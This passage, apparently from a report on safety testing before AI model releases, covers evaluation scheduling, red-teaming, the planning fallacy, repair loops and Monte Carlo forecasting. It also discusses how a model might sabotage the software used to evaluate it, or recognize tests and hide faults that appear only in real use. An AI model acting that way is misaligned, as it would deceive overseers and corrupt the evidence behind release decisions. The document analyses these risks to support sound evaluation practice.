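Some of the evidence for an assessment also can't be collected until employees have used the model. Benchmarks could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully do an entry-level researcher's job with current or near-future tools.

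Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyze the results and fix problems. This relieves a shortage of engineers, but it makes the evidence about the model depend partly on the model itself. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it. It did not consider the risk significant, because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

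The critique *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it. This is a strong objection to the claim that tests found no dangerous goals, since the model may have worked on the software behind some of those tests. It is a weaker objection to the argument from training methods, which does not rest on those results alone. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 adds that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This last argument will weaken as models become more reliable.

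The shortcut can also weaken the evidence when the model has no bad intentions. A model that misunderstands a task and fails it may misunderstand the task again when it investigates the failure, and wrongly blame the test software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evaluation code contains a serious error, and a separate reviewer would miss one such error in five. The chance that an error survives is then 2%. If the reviewer accepts the model's explanation without checking the code, the chance is close to 10%. Anthropic warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A lab could use a different model for debugging and have a person check every change that could affect a score, but the schedule would need to include time for that check.

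Later system cards report that Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wide internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviews before internal deployment, so the review seems to have become a regular step. Even with the review, the company found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

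Anthropic shortened its description of the final decision in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. It wrote that experts document their findings, colleagues give feedback and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. This description does not mention a separate review team, though the company may still conduct the stress-testing review. Neither this card nor the September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on time pressure like the one in the Opus 4.6 card, so it is unclear whether models still help debug their own evaluations.

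Both cards include Claude's review of the alignment assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it cannot replace an independent review. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in that assessment came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Testing on earlier checkpoints

When training runs late, a lab can recover some of the lost time by testing a checkpoint. In the example where the release candidate arrives on day 15, outside testers have access from day 9, so they could test a checkpoint for seven days and then the candidate on days 16 to 20. Without the checkpoint, they would have only those last five days. They could also report problems while engineers are still training the model.

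The released model may still differ from the checkpoint. Anthropic found that some snapshots (its word for checkpoints) of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons tests, while others did better on hacking or autonomy. To be cautious, it included every snapshot's scores in its final assessment, and many of the dangerous-capability results it published came from whichever snapshot scored highest. Testing several snapshots reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability because one version is weak, but finding an ability that appears only in the last stage of training requires testing the final version too.

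Keeping the best score from any checkpoint would be a mistake for safeguards. If a checkpoint refuses 99% of harmful requests and the release candidate refuses 95%, the higher figure overstates how often the released model will refuse them. Labs should therefore test refusals, filters and honesty on the release candidate, especially if engineers are still adjusting them late in training.

Expert panels are harder to place in the schedule because they are slow. The experts who tested an early checkpoint of Mythos 5.1 found that it made overly optimistic plans and needed knowledgeable users to catch its errors. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the final model too, but noted that they may have been more pronounced in the checkpoint. If so, the panel's ratings could somewhat understate how helpful the final model is.

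A lab can reduce this risk by running the same short set of automated tests on the checkpoint and the release candidate. If the scores are close, the lab has some reason to keep the experts' results, though short tests can miss the kind of judgement the experts were there to assess. If the scores differ, the experts should repeat their work, and the schedule needs room for that. In the example, suppose the panel finishes testing a checkpoint before the candidate is ready on day 10. Staff could compare the two versions on days 11 and 12, and the experts could repeat the full eight days of red-teaming by day 20. If the candidate arrived one day late, repeating the full exercise would delay the launch.

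## Estimating task times, failed tests and repairs

The 27-day plan gave expert red-teaming exactly eight days. Nobody knows in advance how long it will take, so a forecaster needs a range of durations for each task to estimate the probability of finishing on time. The people who will do the work usually supply that range, and they tend to underestimate the durations and make the range too narrow. Failed tests then add rounds of repair that the plan may not include.

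### Three-point estimates

A planner can ask how many days the task would take if it went well (*a*), how many it would most likely take (*m*), and how many it would take if it went badly (*b*). Suppose the leader of the red team answers 6, 8 and 16.

The simplest way to turn these answers into probabilities is a triangular distribution. The likelihood climbs in a straight line from zero at *a* to a peak at *m*, then falls in a straight line to zero at *b*:

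mean = (*a* + *m* + *b*) / 3 = 10 days

standard deviation = √[(*a*² + *m*² + *b*² − *am* − *ab* − *mb*) / 18] ≈ 2.2 days

chance of finishing by *m* = (*m* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) = 20%

The other common choice comes from PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which the US Navy developed in the 1950s. It gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6 = 9 days

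standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6 ≈ 1.7 days

PERT replaces the triangle with a smooth curve called a beta distribution, which gives about a 33% chance of finishing within eight days. Eight days is the most likely duration under both distributions, but the team will probably take longer, because the task can finish up to eight days late and at most two days early. A plan that uses the most likely duration for every task is therefore optimistic even if all the experts' estimates are accurate.

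GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* points out that these ranges do not show which risks they allow for. In its example of building a house, a manager expects drywall to take four days and gives six as the worst case. The extra two days might allow for missing materials, slow workers, bad weather, late design changes or some mixture of these. Similarly, the red-team leader's 16 days might allow for an absent expert, a broken sandbox or a failed test that the team has to repeat. If the planner also adds time for failed tests elsewhere, the estimate may count them twice. The planner should ask how long the exercise would take if the model passed, and estimate the repairs separately.

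Records of past tasks would be a better basis for the range than an expert's guess, but planners often lack them. In *Schedule Risk at Early Acquisition*, Magasic and Kitchin (2024) write that sources of cost data often leave out schedules. They suggest setting ranges for groups of related tasks when a plan has too many small tasks to estimate each one well. They also describe a Navy program for which their consulting firm combined expert judgment with data from similar programs. The firm forecast that one milestone would come 8.5 months after the vendor's planned date and found no chance of meeting that date. The actual delay was longer than 8.5 months, so even a forecast that allowed for risk was too optimistic.

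### How far people underestimate

The best-known evidence on this bias is *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), in which 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their honors theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best-estimate date. The students also gave a date that assumed everything went as poorly as it possibly could. That date averaged 48.6 days away, and fewer than half finished by it. These averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger.

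Students who expected to take longer still generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. This suggests that a planner should correct such estimates rather than discard them.

In a second study, students were on average 74% certain that they would finish an academic project by the time they predicted, but 37% did. A third study recorded students thinking aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts described how the work would go, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects. Students seemed to picture a plan that worked and then estimate how long it would take.

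Kahneman and Tversky had already explained why this way of estimating fails in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no unusual weather. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can still be high. If a safety plan depends on 15 things going right, and each independently has a 95% chance, all 15 go right only 46% of the time.

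Unlike a thesis, which is one person's work, a release involves teams, managers and outside testers. But the bias also affects people other than students. Both papers cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated repair times at power stations, and *Backward planning*, a later article on the subject, reports the same bias for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. None of this research measured safety work at AI labs, so a lab should not copy the thesis students' ratio of 1.6 actual days per predicted day into its schedule.

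People also set their low and high estimates too close together. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside about 2% of the ranges, but it typically fell outside more than 25% of them. Telling people to widen their ranges did little to help.

A planner can allow for this by treating the expert's lowest and highest estimates as the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of as absolute limits. For the red team's answers of 6, 8 and 16 days, the triangular distribution then runs from about 3 days to nearly 21. Its mean rises only from 10 days to 10.6, but the task now has a 10% chance of taking longer than the 16 days given as the worst case.

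### Correcting an estimate with past releases

Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects (the reference class) usually take, as well as what might happen in this one. When projects differ too much to compare in days or dollars, they suggested comparing the percentage by which each exceeded its plan. Two model releases may need very different tests, but the same planning habits may produce similar percentage overruns.

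Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues have applied a simplified form of this idea. According to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, they compared predicted costs with actual costs for a large sample of projects. An AI lab can compare predicted days with actual days in the same way, but it has far fewer projects to use.

Suppose a lab has records for five releases. Dividing the actual days of safety work by the planned days gives ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1, which average 1.4. If the team estimates 20 days for the next release, the corrected estimate is 28 days.

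The team may object that the next release will be easier, perhaps because it can reuse the test software. Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for deciding how far to accept this kind of argument:

corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (team's estimate − class average)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the team's past predictions and the outcomes, which is 1 if the predictions were perfectly informative and 0 if they were useless. A lab with few records can approximate it by comparing past releases in pairs. If the team correctly predicted which release would overrun more in a fraction *q* of the pairs, *ρ* is roughly 2*q* − 1. For example, five releases make ten pairs, and if the team was right about seven of those pairs, *ρ* is about 0.4. If it now predicts a ratio of 1.1, the corrected ratio is 1.4 + 0.4 × (1.1 − 1.4) = 1.28, or about 26 days.

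If the team predicted before every past release that it would finish exactly on plan, its predictions were the same for easy and hard releases, so the lab has no evidence that the team can recognize an easy one. The safest choice is then to use the class average of 28 days.

Five releases are too few to give precise probabilities. If the next release is like the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so the chance that it exceeds all five earlier ratios is one in six. With *n* past releases, the chance that the next ratio is no higher than the *k*th smallest is *k*/(*n* + 1). For the 20-day estimate, 30 days gives a 67% chance of finishing (4/6) and 42 days gives 83% (5/6). Five releases are too few to set a date with a 90% chance. With ten, the largest ratio would give 91%, but that date would depend entirely on the worst case.

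The true average behind these five ratios is also uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.9. The lab could get more data by using individual tasks. Five releases with eight tasks each give 40 ratios, but tasks in the same release share causes of delay, such as a late release candidate, so they provide much less information than 40 independent cases would. The lab could also add software projects from other companies, but these may not be comparable.

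With so few cases, removing one can change the estimate a lot. If someone drops the release with the ratio of 2.1 as a special case, the average falls to about 1.2 and the estimate falls from 28 days to 24.5. Buehler and colleagues found that students who finished late rated the causes as more temporary and more specific to the task than students who finished on time did. A lab should keep the 2.1 release unless the cause cannot recur and nobody has a reason to expect a different problem in its place. It should also keep abandoned and unfinished releases, recording the time spent so far as a minimum.

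Past durations also reflect the deadlines people had. Buehler and colleagues gave students the same computer assignment, which took about an hour, and randomly set a deadline of one or two weeks. Students with one week finished after an average of 4.3 days, and students with two weeks finished after an average of 9.1. A lab's record may likewise show that a task took 20 days because managers allowed 20 days. The length of an outside tester's access window reflects how long the lab gave access, not how long the tests needed. If staff cut the scope to meet the date, a ratio of 1.0 is worse than no data. The lab should use the day on which the team finished its original list, or record that the team never finished it for that release.

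Some students only recalled similar assignments before predicting when they would finish, and they remained too optimistic. Others worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, then described how that could happen. On average this second group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by the time they had predicted, against 29% in a group that received no such instructions. But the typical error for an individual prediction was still almost two days in both groups. The exercise removed the optimism but did not make students better at telling which assignments would take longest. Similarly, a corrected lab forecast should be right more often but still miss many individual releases by a wide margin.

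### The repair loop

A repair loop is the cycle of a failed test, a fix and a retest. In the simplest model, each test fails with probability *p*, and each round of repair and retesting takes *d* days. The team needs at least one round with probability *p*, at least two with probability *p*², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of rounds:

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

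The expected repair time is therefore *dp*/(1 − *p*) days. This does not include the original test, which is already in the plan.

In the 27-day example, fixing a jailbreak took four days and rerunning the automated evaluations took five, so *d* is 9. If each test has a 40% chance of failing, the expected repair time is 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 days. But repairs take no time in 60% of cases, nine days in 24%, 18 days in about 10%, and at least 27 days in about 6%. A planner who adds the six-day average therefore has the same 60% chance of finishing this part of the work on time as one who adds nothing. Adding nine days raises the chance to 84%, and adding 18 raises it to about 94%.

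The tail grows quickly with the chance of failure:

| Chance that each test fails | Expected repair time | Chance of no repairs | Chance of at least 27 days of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 days | 80% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 6 days | 60% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 13.5 days | 40% | 21.6% |
| 80% | 36 days | 20% | 51.2% |

The planner will rarely know *p*, and using a single average for it understates the risk. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 20% chance of failure in each round, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. The average is still 40%, but the expected repair time rises from 6 days to 7.9, and the chance of at least 27 days of repairs rises from 6.4% to 11.2%.

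Each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next test fails rises from 40% before any testing to 50% after one failure and 56% after two. Many teams would instead assume that, after two failed attempts, the next fix is bound to work.

Repairs can also cause new failures. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a statistician's account of research on software testing, notes that fixing one bug often creates others. AI models may be more prone to this problem because further training can unintentionally change other behavior. A stricter filter that stops questions about weapons may also block ordinary biology homework, causing the system to fail a different test.

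A repaired model is more likely to fail the next full round of tests when there are more finish criteria. If a fix solves the original problem 90% of the time and has a 3% chance of breaking each of ten other criteria, the model fails that round 34% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.97¹⁰). With 30 other criteria, it fails 64% of the time. A lab that adds tests may therefore need more time for repairs as well as for testing. Rerunning only the tests closest to the change could save time but would miss any damage elsewhere.

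*p* may also fall, because engineers learn from each failed fix and can automatically repeat every attack that has worked before. However, red-teamers learn too, and may attack the repaired model more skillfully than the original. If the chance of failure starts at 40% and halves each round, expected repair time is 4.4 days. If it instead rises to 60% after the first failure and stays there, expected repair time is 9 days. A lab can check which pattern fits by recording the result of every retest, including failures on tests that the model had already passed.

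The length of a round can also vary. An urgent filter change may take a day, while a new training run and another expert panel could take weeks. The planner can give *d* its own three-point estimate, which should include any wait for a specialist who is busy with another model.

### Searches without a natural end

The repair loop assumes that someone has found the fault. Some tasks end when a fixed list of work is done, such as running every trial of a benchmark and checking the scores. A search for unknown jailbreaks has no such end, because some may remain even if the team finds none.

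In 1988 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows published a rule for when software companies should stop looking for bugs. It compares the cost of another day of testing with the value of finding the bugs that day is likely to reveal. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* explains a simple version, in which testers find each bug independently of the others and at the same rate, *μ*. Another day of testing costs *f*, including the cost of delaying the release. Fixing a bug after release costs *c* more than fixing it before.

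After *t* days, testers have found *k* bugs. In this model they should have found a fraction 1 − *e*^(−*μt*) of the total by then, so the estimated number left is *k*/(*e*^(*μt*) − 1). Another day would find about *μ* times that number, saving *c* for each. Testing should stop when this saving no longer exceeds *f*, which happens when

(*f*/*c*) × (*e*^(*μt*) − 1)/*μ* ≥ *k*

At that point the expected number of remaining bugs is *f*/(*cμ*).

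In the account's simulation of software with 1,250 bugs, an early fix saves one-fifth of the cost of a testing day. The rule stops the search on day 82, with 989 bugs found and about 261 left. If an early fix saves the full cost of a testing day, the search lasts about twice as long and leaves about 50. Testing under this rule can therefore end before every bug is found, and when it ends depends heavily on what the remaining bugs cost.

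A red team could use the same arithmetic. If it has found 12 jailbreaks in 20 days and has a 5% daily chance of finding any particular one, it would estimate that about seven remain. If the lab thinks each jailbreak found after release costs as much as ten days of testing, the search should last until about day 45, when two would be left. If the full cost to the public is four times as high, the search should last until about day 73, so a lab that counts only its own costs will stop too early.

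The rule needs a known distribution of discovery times, but Dalal and Mallows (1990) later worked on variants without that requirement. The usual models also assume that the software does not change during testing. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, called this assumption "usually unwarranted" and tried a different method on a large system that gained a substantial amount of code during testing. Their method better fits an AI model that engineers repair between rounds of red-teaming.

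A model that recognizes tests causes a more serious problem. The rule uses the faults testers have found to estimate how many remain, and it assumes that the same kind of testing could eventually find the rest. Suppose the red team's model also has five faults that appear only when it treats a situation as real. These never show up in tests, so discoveries level off as before and the rule still ends the search on day 45, with seven faults remaining instead of two. More days of the same testing would not reveal the five hidden faults.

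A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when the lab is testing whether it would evade monitoring or break out of its sandbox, since the model could behave well only during the test. It matters less for a filter that checks test requests and real ones the same way. The lab can make its tests more realistic, look for signs that the model recognizes them, and train some copies of the model to have known hidden faults. If testers find only six of ten planted faults, a week of testing that finds no faults in the real model is weak evidence that it is safe. Even finding all ten would leave some doubt, because natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

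To schedule a search, the planner needs a minimum length and a rule for extending it. The planner might allow 20 days, then add five more whenever testers have found a serious new fault in the last five days. Like any other finish criterion, this rule has to be written down before the search begins.

### Repairs nobody knows how to make

Some failures have no known repair. For example, a lab may discover that its model sometimes works against its instructions and have no reliable way to train that behavior out. An engineer could still give a three-point estimate of the repair time, but would have no completed repairs to base it on. Because the repair requires research, it is more useful to ask how fast that research would have to go to meet the release date.

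In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks this question about a much larger problem than a single release. His model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control below a ceiling. The regulator also promises to limit how far development falls behind its full-speed schedule, so that a rival cannot catch up. Gan calculates whether safety research could allow the regulator to keep both promises.

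He measures danger as a hazard rate, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet. In his main scenario, the final model has a hazard of 2.82 a month without any protection from safety research. If that rate stayed constant, there would be a 94% chance of a catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance within a month. Safety research must therefore divide the hazard by about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

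With all of a lab's computing power devoted to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. The minimum time is

ln(2.82/0.0492) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly rate at which safety knowledge can grow. (Multiplying the rounded figures, 5.8 and 2.9, gives slightly less.) Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no schedule can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the research alone would take more than 34 months.

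Passing this test is not enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the model. Gan also works out a plan that includes development, in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Because the lab's supply of computing power keeps growing, development then takes a smaller share of it, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value, but customers get no service for all 30 months. Gan does not establish whether another plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

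The lab normally gives safety research 5% of its computing power. Raising that share to 100%, a 20-fold increase, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that adding computing power has diminishing returns for the rest.

Many of the inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18-month development period, the year of allowable delay and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. It also judged that a system of outside risk assessment would cut that chance to 40%. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that drop. Under this "assumed productivity", a month of research at the normal share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. His values for the growth rate of computing power and the returns to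 safety research are illustrative. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

The ceiling also depends on other assumptions. Gan set it so that one particular way of obeying it would use exactly the 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity. The ceiling therefore shrinks with the hazard, so starting from a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 75% leaves the 0.57 unchanged. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the figure falls to 0.50. The result is fairly stable within the model, but the judgments behind it could still be wrong.

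The model also assumes that what researchers learn from early AI systems fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as AI systems improved, the year of early research would provide much less protection. When the scenario counts only the danger from operating AI models, the plan would then require more productive research than Gan assumed.

A lab can use the same arithmetic for a single release if it can measure what it needs to reduce. Suppose a type of attack works 16% of the time and the finish criterion is 1%, which is four halvings away. If each halving took two weeks in earlier research, the repair will take at least eight weeks, and a team with six weeks left would have to work a third faster than before. The estimate is rough, since the last halving may be much harder than the first, but it can show that a date is unrealistic before anyone builds a detailed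 schedule.

Where the lab has no past progress to measure, the forecaster should estimate the chance that anyone will find a repair by the deadline. If there is a 30% chance that nobody will, the on-time probability cannot be higher than 70%, however well the other tasks go. An average repair time would be misleading because a repair might never be found. If the finish criteria allow another mitigation, such as releasing the model only to selected users, the forecaster can estimate that option separately, including the time needed to show that the restriction works.

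## Calculating the probability of finishing on time

Once every task has a range of durations, the forecaster has to combine them into one probability for the whole release. Adding up the typical durations along the critical path is too optimistic, mainly because the report and the launch decision have to wait for several parallel strands of work to finish.

### Merge bias

Suppose three tasks must all finish before anyone can write the report, and each independently has an 80% chance of finishing by day 10. The chance that all three finish by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Each team leader can correctly tell the launch manager that their team will probably be on time, even though the report will start late about half the time. Schedulers call this merge bias, the extra delay when several uncertain tasks must all finish before the next can start.

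When a task can't start until several teams finish, early finishes do not make up for late ones. If two teams finish two days early and the third finishes four days late, the report that needs all three starts four days late. But in a chain of tasks, time saved on one can offset time lost on another.

A milestone is less likely to be reached on time when more tasks must finish before it. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a house whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and adding a heating test with the same chance lowers it to 22%. GAO also examined a Coast Guard cutter's schedule, in which 57 tasks led into one delivery milestone. If each task had an independent 99% chance of being ready, the chance that all 57 would be ready was only about 56%. The program had not calculated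 this risk because its contract did not require the analysis.

For three tasks to have an 80% chance of all being ready, each needs about a 93% chance. With ten tasks, each needs about 98%. Float reduces the problem, since a task that nearly always finishes a week before anyone needs it will rarely hold up the others.

### A release worked out by hand

An invented example shows how merge bias and repairs combine. A lab plans to release a model 20 working days after engineers freeze the release candidate. Internal evaluations, outside testing and red-teaming of the safeguards all start at the same time. When all three have finished, engineers repair whatever failed. Staff then write the report, and executives decide whether to release the model.

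| Stage | Days it may take |
|---|---|
| Each of the three testing strands | 8 (50% chance), 10 (30%) or 14 (20%) |
| Repairs and retests | 0 (60%), 5 (30%) or 10 (10%) |
| Report and decision | 4 |

For now, assume all the durations are independent. The repairs can start only after the slowest strand ends. All three strands finish within eight days with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and within ten days with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. In the remaining 48.8% of cases at least one strand takes 14 days, so 14 days is the most likely duration of the slowest strand, even though each strand is most likely to take eight.

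The report and decision need four days, so testing and repairs have to end by day 16. If testing ends by day 10, the lab has time for a five-day repair but not a ten-day one, and it meets the date 90% of the time. If testing lasts 14 days, the lab has no time for any repair and meets the date only if nothing failed, which happens 60% of the time:

on-time probability = 0.512 × 0.9 + 0.488 × 0.6 ≈ 75%

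The same method gives the chance of finishing on any other day:

| Finish day | Testing + repairs + report | Chance of this day | Chance of finishing by this day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 + 0 + 4 | 7.5% | 8% |
| 14 | 10 + 0 + 4 | 23.2% | 31% |
| 17 | 8 + 5 + 4 | 3.8% | 34% |
| 18 | 14 + 0 + 4 | 29.3% | 64% |
| 19 | 10 + 5 + 4 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 22 | 8 + 10 + 4 | 1.3% | 77% |
| 23 | 14 + 5 + 4 | 14.6% | 91% |
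| 24 | 10 + 10 + 4 | 3.9% | 95% |
| 28 | 14 + 10 + 4 | 4.9% | 100% |

A planner who added up the most likely times would expect to finish on day 12 (8 + 0 + 4), which has an 8% chance. The average finish is 18.2 days, because testing takes 11.7 days on average in the slowest of the three strands. A more careful planner who added up the averages along only one strand would get 16.3 days (9.8 of testing, 2.5 of repairs and 4 of reporting) and overestimate the time to spare at almost four days.

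PERT, the Navy's planning method, originally had this flaw too. It found the path that was longest on average, added up the averages and variances along it, and treated the finish date as normally distributed. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, noted that this way of estimating the average duration is always optimistic. For the example, PERT gives an on-time probability of 82% when the true figure is 75%, and for a release on day 17 it gives 57% when the true figure is 34%. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which the error made a manager's very poor chances look very good. PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using PERT to analyze risk in any schedule with parallel paths.

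If the release candidate arrives three days late and the release date stays the same, the lab has 17 days left and its chance of finishing on time falls from 75% to 34%. A 14-day test no longer fits even if the model passes everything, and a 10-day test leaves no time for repairs. If the candidate arrives on time, moving the release back by three days raises the chance from 75% to 91%, but moving it back by one day does not raise it. Real durations vary more smoothly than the ones used here, but repairs often come in whole rounds, so a small extension can fail to help if it is too short for another round.

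### Delays with a common cause

The three strands probably aren't independent, since they test the same model and may use the same computers. If an overloaded server slows the internal evaluations, it may slow the outside testers too. If the strands' durations were perfectly correlated, all three would take the same time, whether eight, ten or 14 days. Waiting for all three would then take no longer than waiting for one, so the on-time probability would rise to 84% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6).

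Tasks that share problems are more likely to all finish on time than independent tasks with the same individual odds. *JCL in a Nutshell* (Druker, 2010), a presentation for cost estimators, gives the example of two friends driving to a restaurant, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 5:30. The chance that both arrive on time is 25% if their journeys are independent, 33% if traffic and weather affect both of them, with a correlation of 0.5, and 50% if they take the same car. A forecaster who treats a release's parallel tasks as independent will therefore usually overstate merge bias.

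Correlation between tasks that follow one another instead makes both very early and very late finishes more likely, because long tasks tend to occur together and so do short ones. For example, a model that is hard to test may also be hard to repair, so a delay in testing tends to be followed by a delay in repairs. GAO added a strong correlation between the durations of related jobs in a simulated schedule for building a house. The median finish date barely changed, but the date by which the house had an 80% chance of being finished moved from March 4 to March 9.

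Both effects can occur in one release. Suppose the three testing strands are independent, but the slowest testing always comes with the longest repairs and the fastest testing with the shortest. The chance of finishing by day 20 then falls from 75% to 60%, and the chance of needing all 28 days doubles to 10%, but the chance of finishing within 14 days rises from 31% to 51%. A forecaster therefore needs to know which tasks share a problem, as well as how strongly their durations are related.

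Few labs will have enough past releases to measure these correlations. Druker suggests a correlation of 0.25 for different people working on different components, 0.5 if either the people or the component is the same, and 0.75 if both are. These are rules of thumb from the satellite industry, and it isn't clear how well they apply to software. GAO prefers to list the shared causes of delay. If a forecaster lists "the test servers fail" as one risk and links it to all three strands, a failure will delay all three, and nobody has to guess a correlation.

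### What a punctual record can hide

Testing and reporting in the example take at most 18 days, so a lab that waives every failure will always meet the 20-day deadline, but 40% of its releases will have a known, unrepaired failure. If the lab waives failures only when repairs would run past day 20, it will still always meet the deadline, and about 25% of its releases will have such a failure.

This makes punctuality a poor way to judge a lab. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to repair every failure or to waive every failure, and then sees it release five models in a row on time. A lab that always repairs has a 75% chance of meeting each date, so it would meet all five only about 24% of the time, while a lab that always waives would meet all five every time. The outsider should then think there is about an 80% chance that the lab waives its failures.

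A lab could also have this record because it allowed 28 days for the same work, which would be enough to always finish on time without waiving anything. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider needs to know how much time the lab allowed, which tests failed and what the lab did about each failure.

### Simulating a larger plan

The example has 81 combinations of durations, few enough to work through by hand. A plan with 30 uncertain tasks and three possible durations for each has about 200 trillion. For plans of that size, forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the schedule thousands of times with randomly drawn task times:

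1. Draw a duration for each task, so that likely durations come up more often than unlikely ones.
2. Decide at random whether each listed risk occurs, using its estimated probability, and lengthen the tasks it affects.
3. Decide at random whether the model passes each test. If it fails, add a repair and a retest, and draw again.
4. Calculate the finish date with the forward pass used for the critical path, and record which tasks were on that path.
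5. Repeat the whole process thousands of times. The on-time probability is the fraction of runs that finish by the release date.

In one run of the example, the computer might draw ten days for internal evaluations, eight for outside testing, 14 for red-teaming and five for repairs. Testing then ends on day 14, repairs end on day 19 and the decision comes on day 23, so the run counts as late, with red-teaming on the critical path. The third step covers the repair loop. A run in which nobody finds a repair counts as late, however distant the release date is.

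The number of runs determines how much the answer depends on the luck of the draw. With *N* runs and a true probability *p*, the estimate will fall within this distance of *p* about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]

The margin is widest when *p* is 50%. A thousand runs then give a margin of about three percentage points, and Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 runs reduce it to one point. Estimating the whole curve of finish dates to within one point takes about 18,500 runs. A modern computer can do that many quickly for most plans. But the margin covers only error from the random draws, so more runs will not correct a bad estimate of how long red-teaming takes.

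Simulation can also account for shared staff. Van Slyke pointed out that if two tasks need the same scarce resource, the program can delay the second until the first has finished. If one team does both the expert red-teaming and the automated evaluations, each simulated run would then include the delay to whichever job goes second.

For the house, GAO replaced each fixed duration with a three-point estimate and ran the simulation. The chance of finishing by February 10, the original completion date, was about 7%. A builder who wanted to be 70% certain of finishing on time would have had to promise March 2.

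These results depend on a sound map of the tasks. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* recommends including all the work and using as few fixed dates as possible, so that a delay to one task carries through to the tasks that depend on it. GAO allows planners to simulate a summary of a very large schedule, but warns that a summary can hide the points where paths merge. If someone condensed the example's three testing strands into one line with the same 8, 10 or 14 days, the on-time probability would appear to rise nine percentage points to 84%, solely because the summary left out the merge.

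### Which tasks and risks matter most

A plan with fixed durations usually has one critical path, but in a simulation the path can change from run to run. Van Slyke proposed a "criticality index" for each task, which is the probability that it lies on the longest path. A forecaster can estimate it as the share of runs in which the task is critical. In the example, each of the three testing strands is critical about 52% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because strands sometimes tie.

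The index shows managers which tasks to watch, but the task with the highest index may not cause much delay. In the example, writing the report and making the decision are critical in every run, yet they always take four days. GAO's *Prioritizing Risks* makes the same point about tasks that are often critical only because a risk elsewhere delays their path.

GAO recommends finding the most important risks by removing one at a time and rerunning the simulation. The delay a risk adds is how much earlier the finish date becomes without it, at a chosen level of certainty such as 80%. The analyst then leaves out the largest risk and repeats the process to find the next one, since the ranking can change. For the house, completing the design before work began made the 80% date 22 days earlier, and making sure machines were available cut another nine days.

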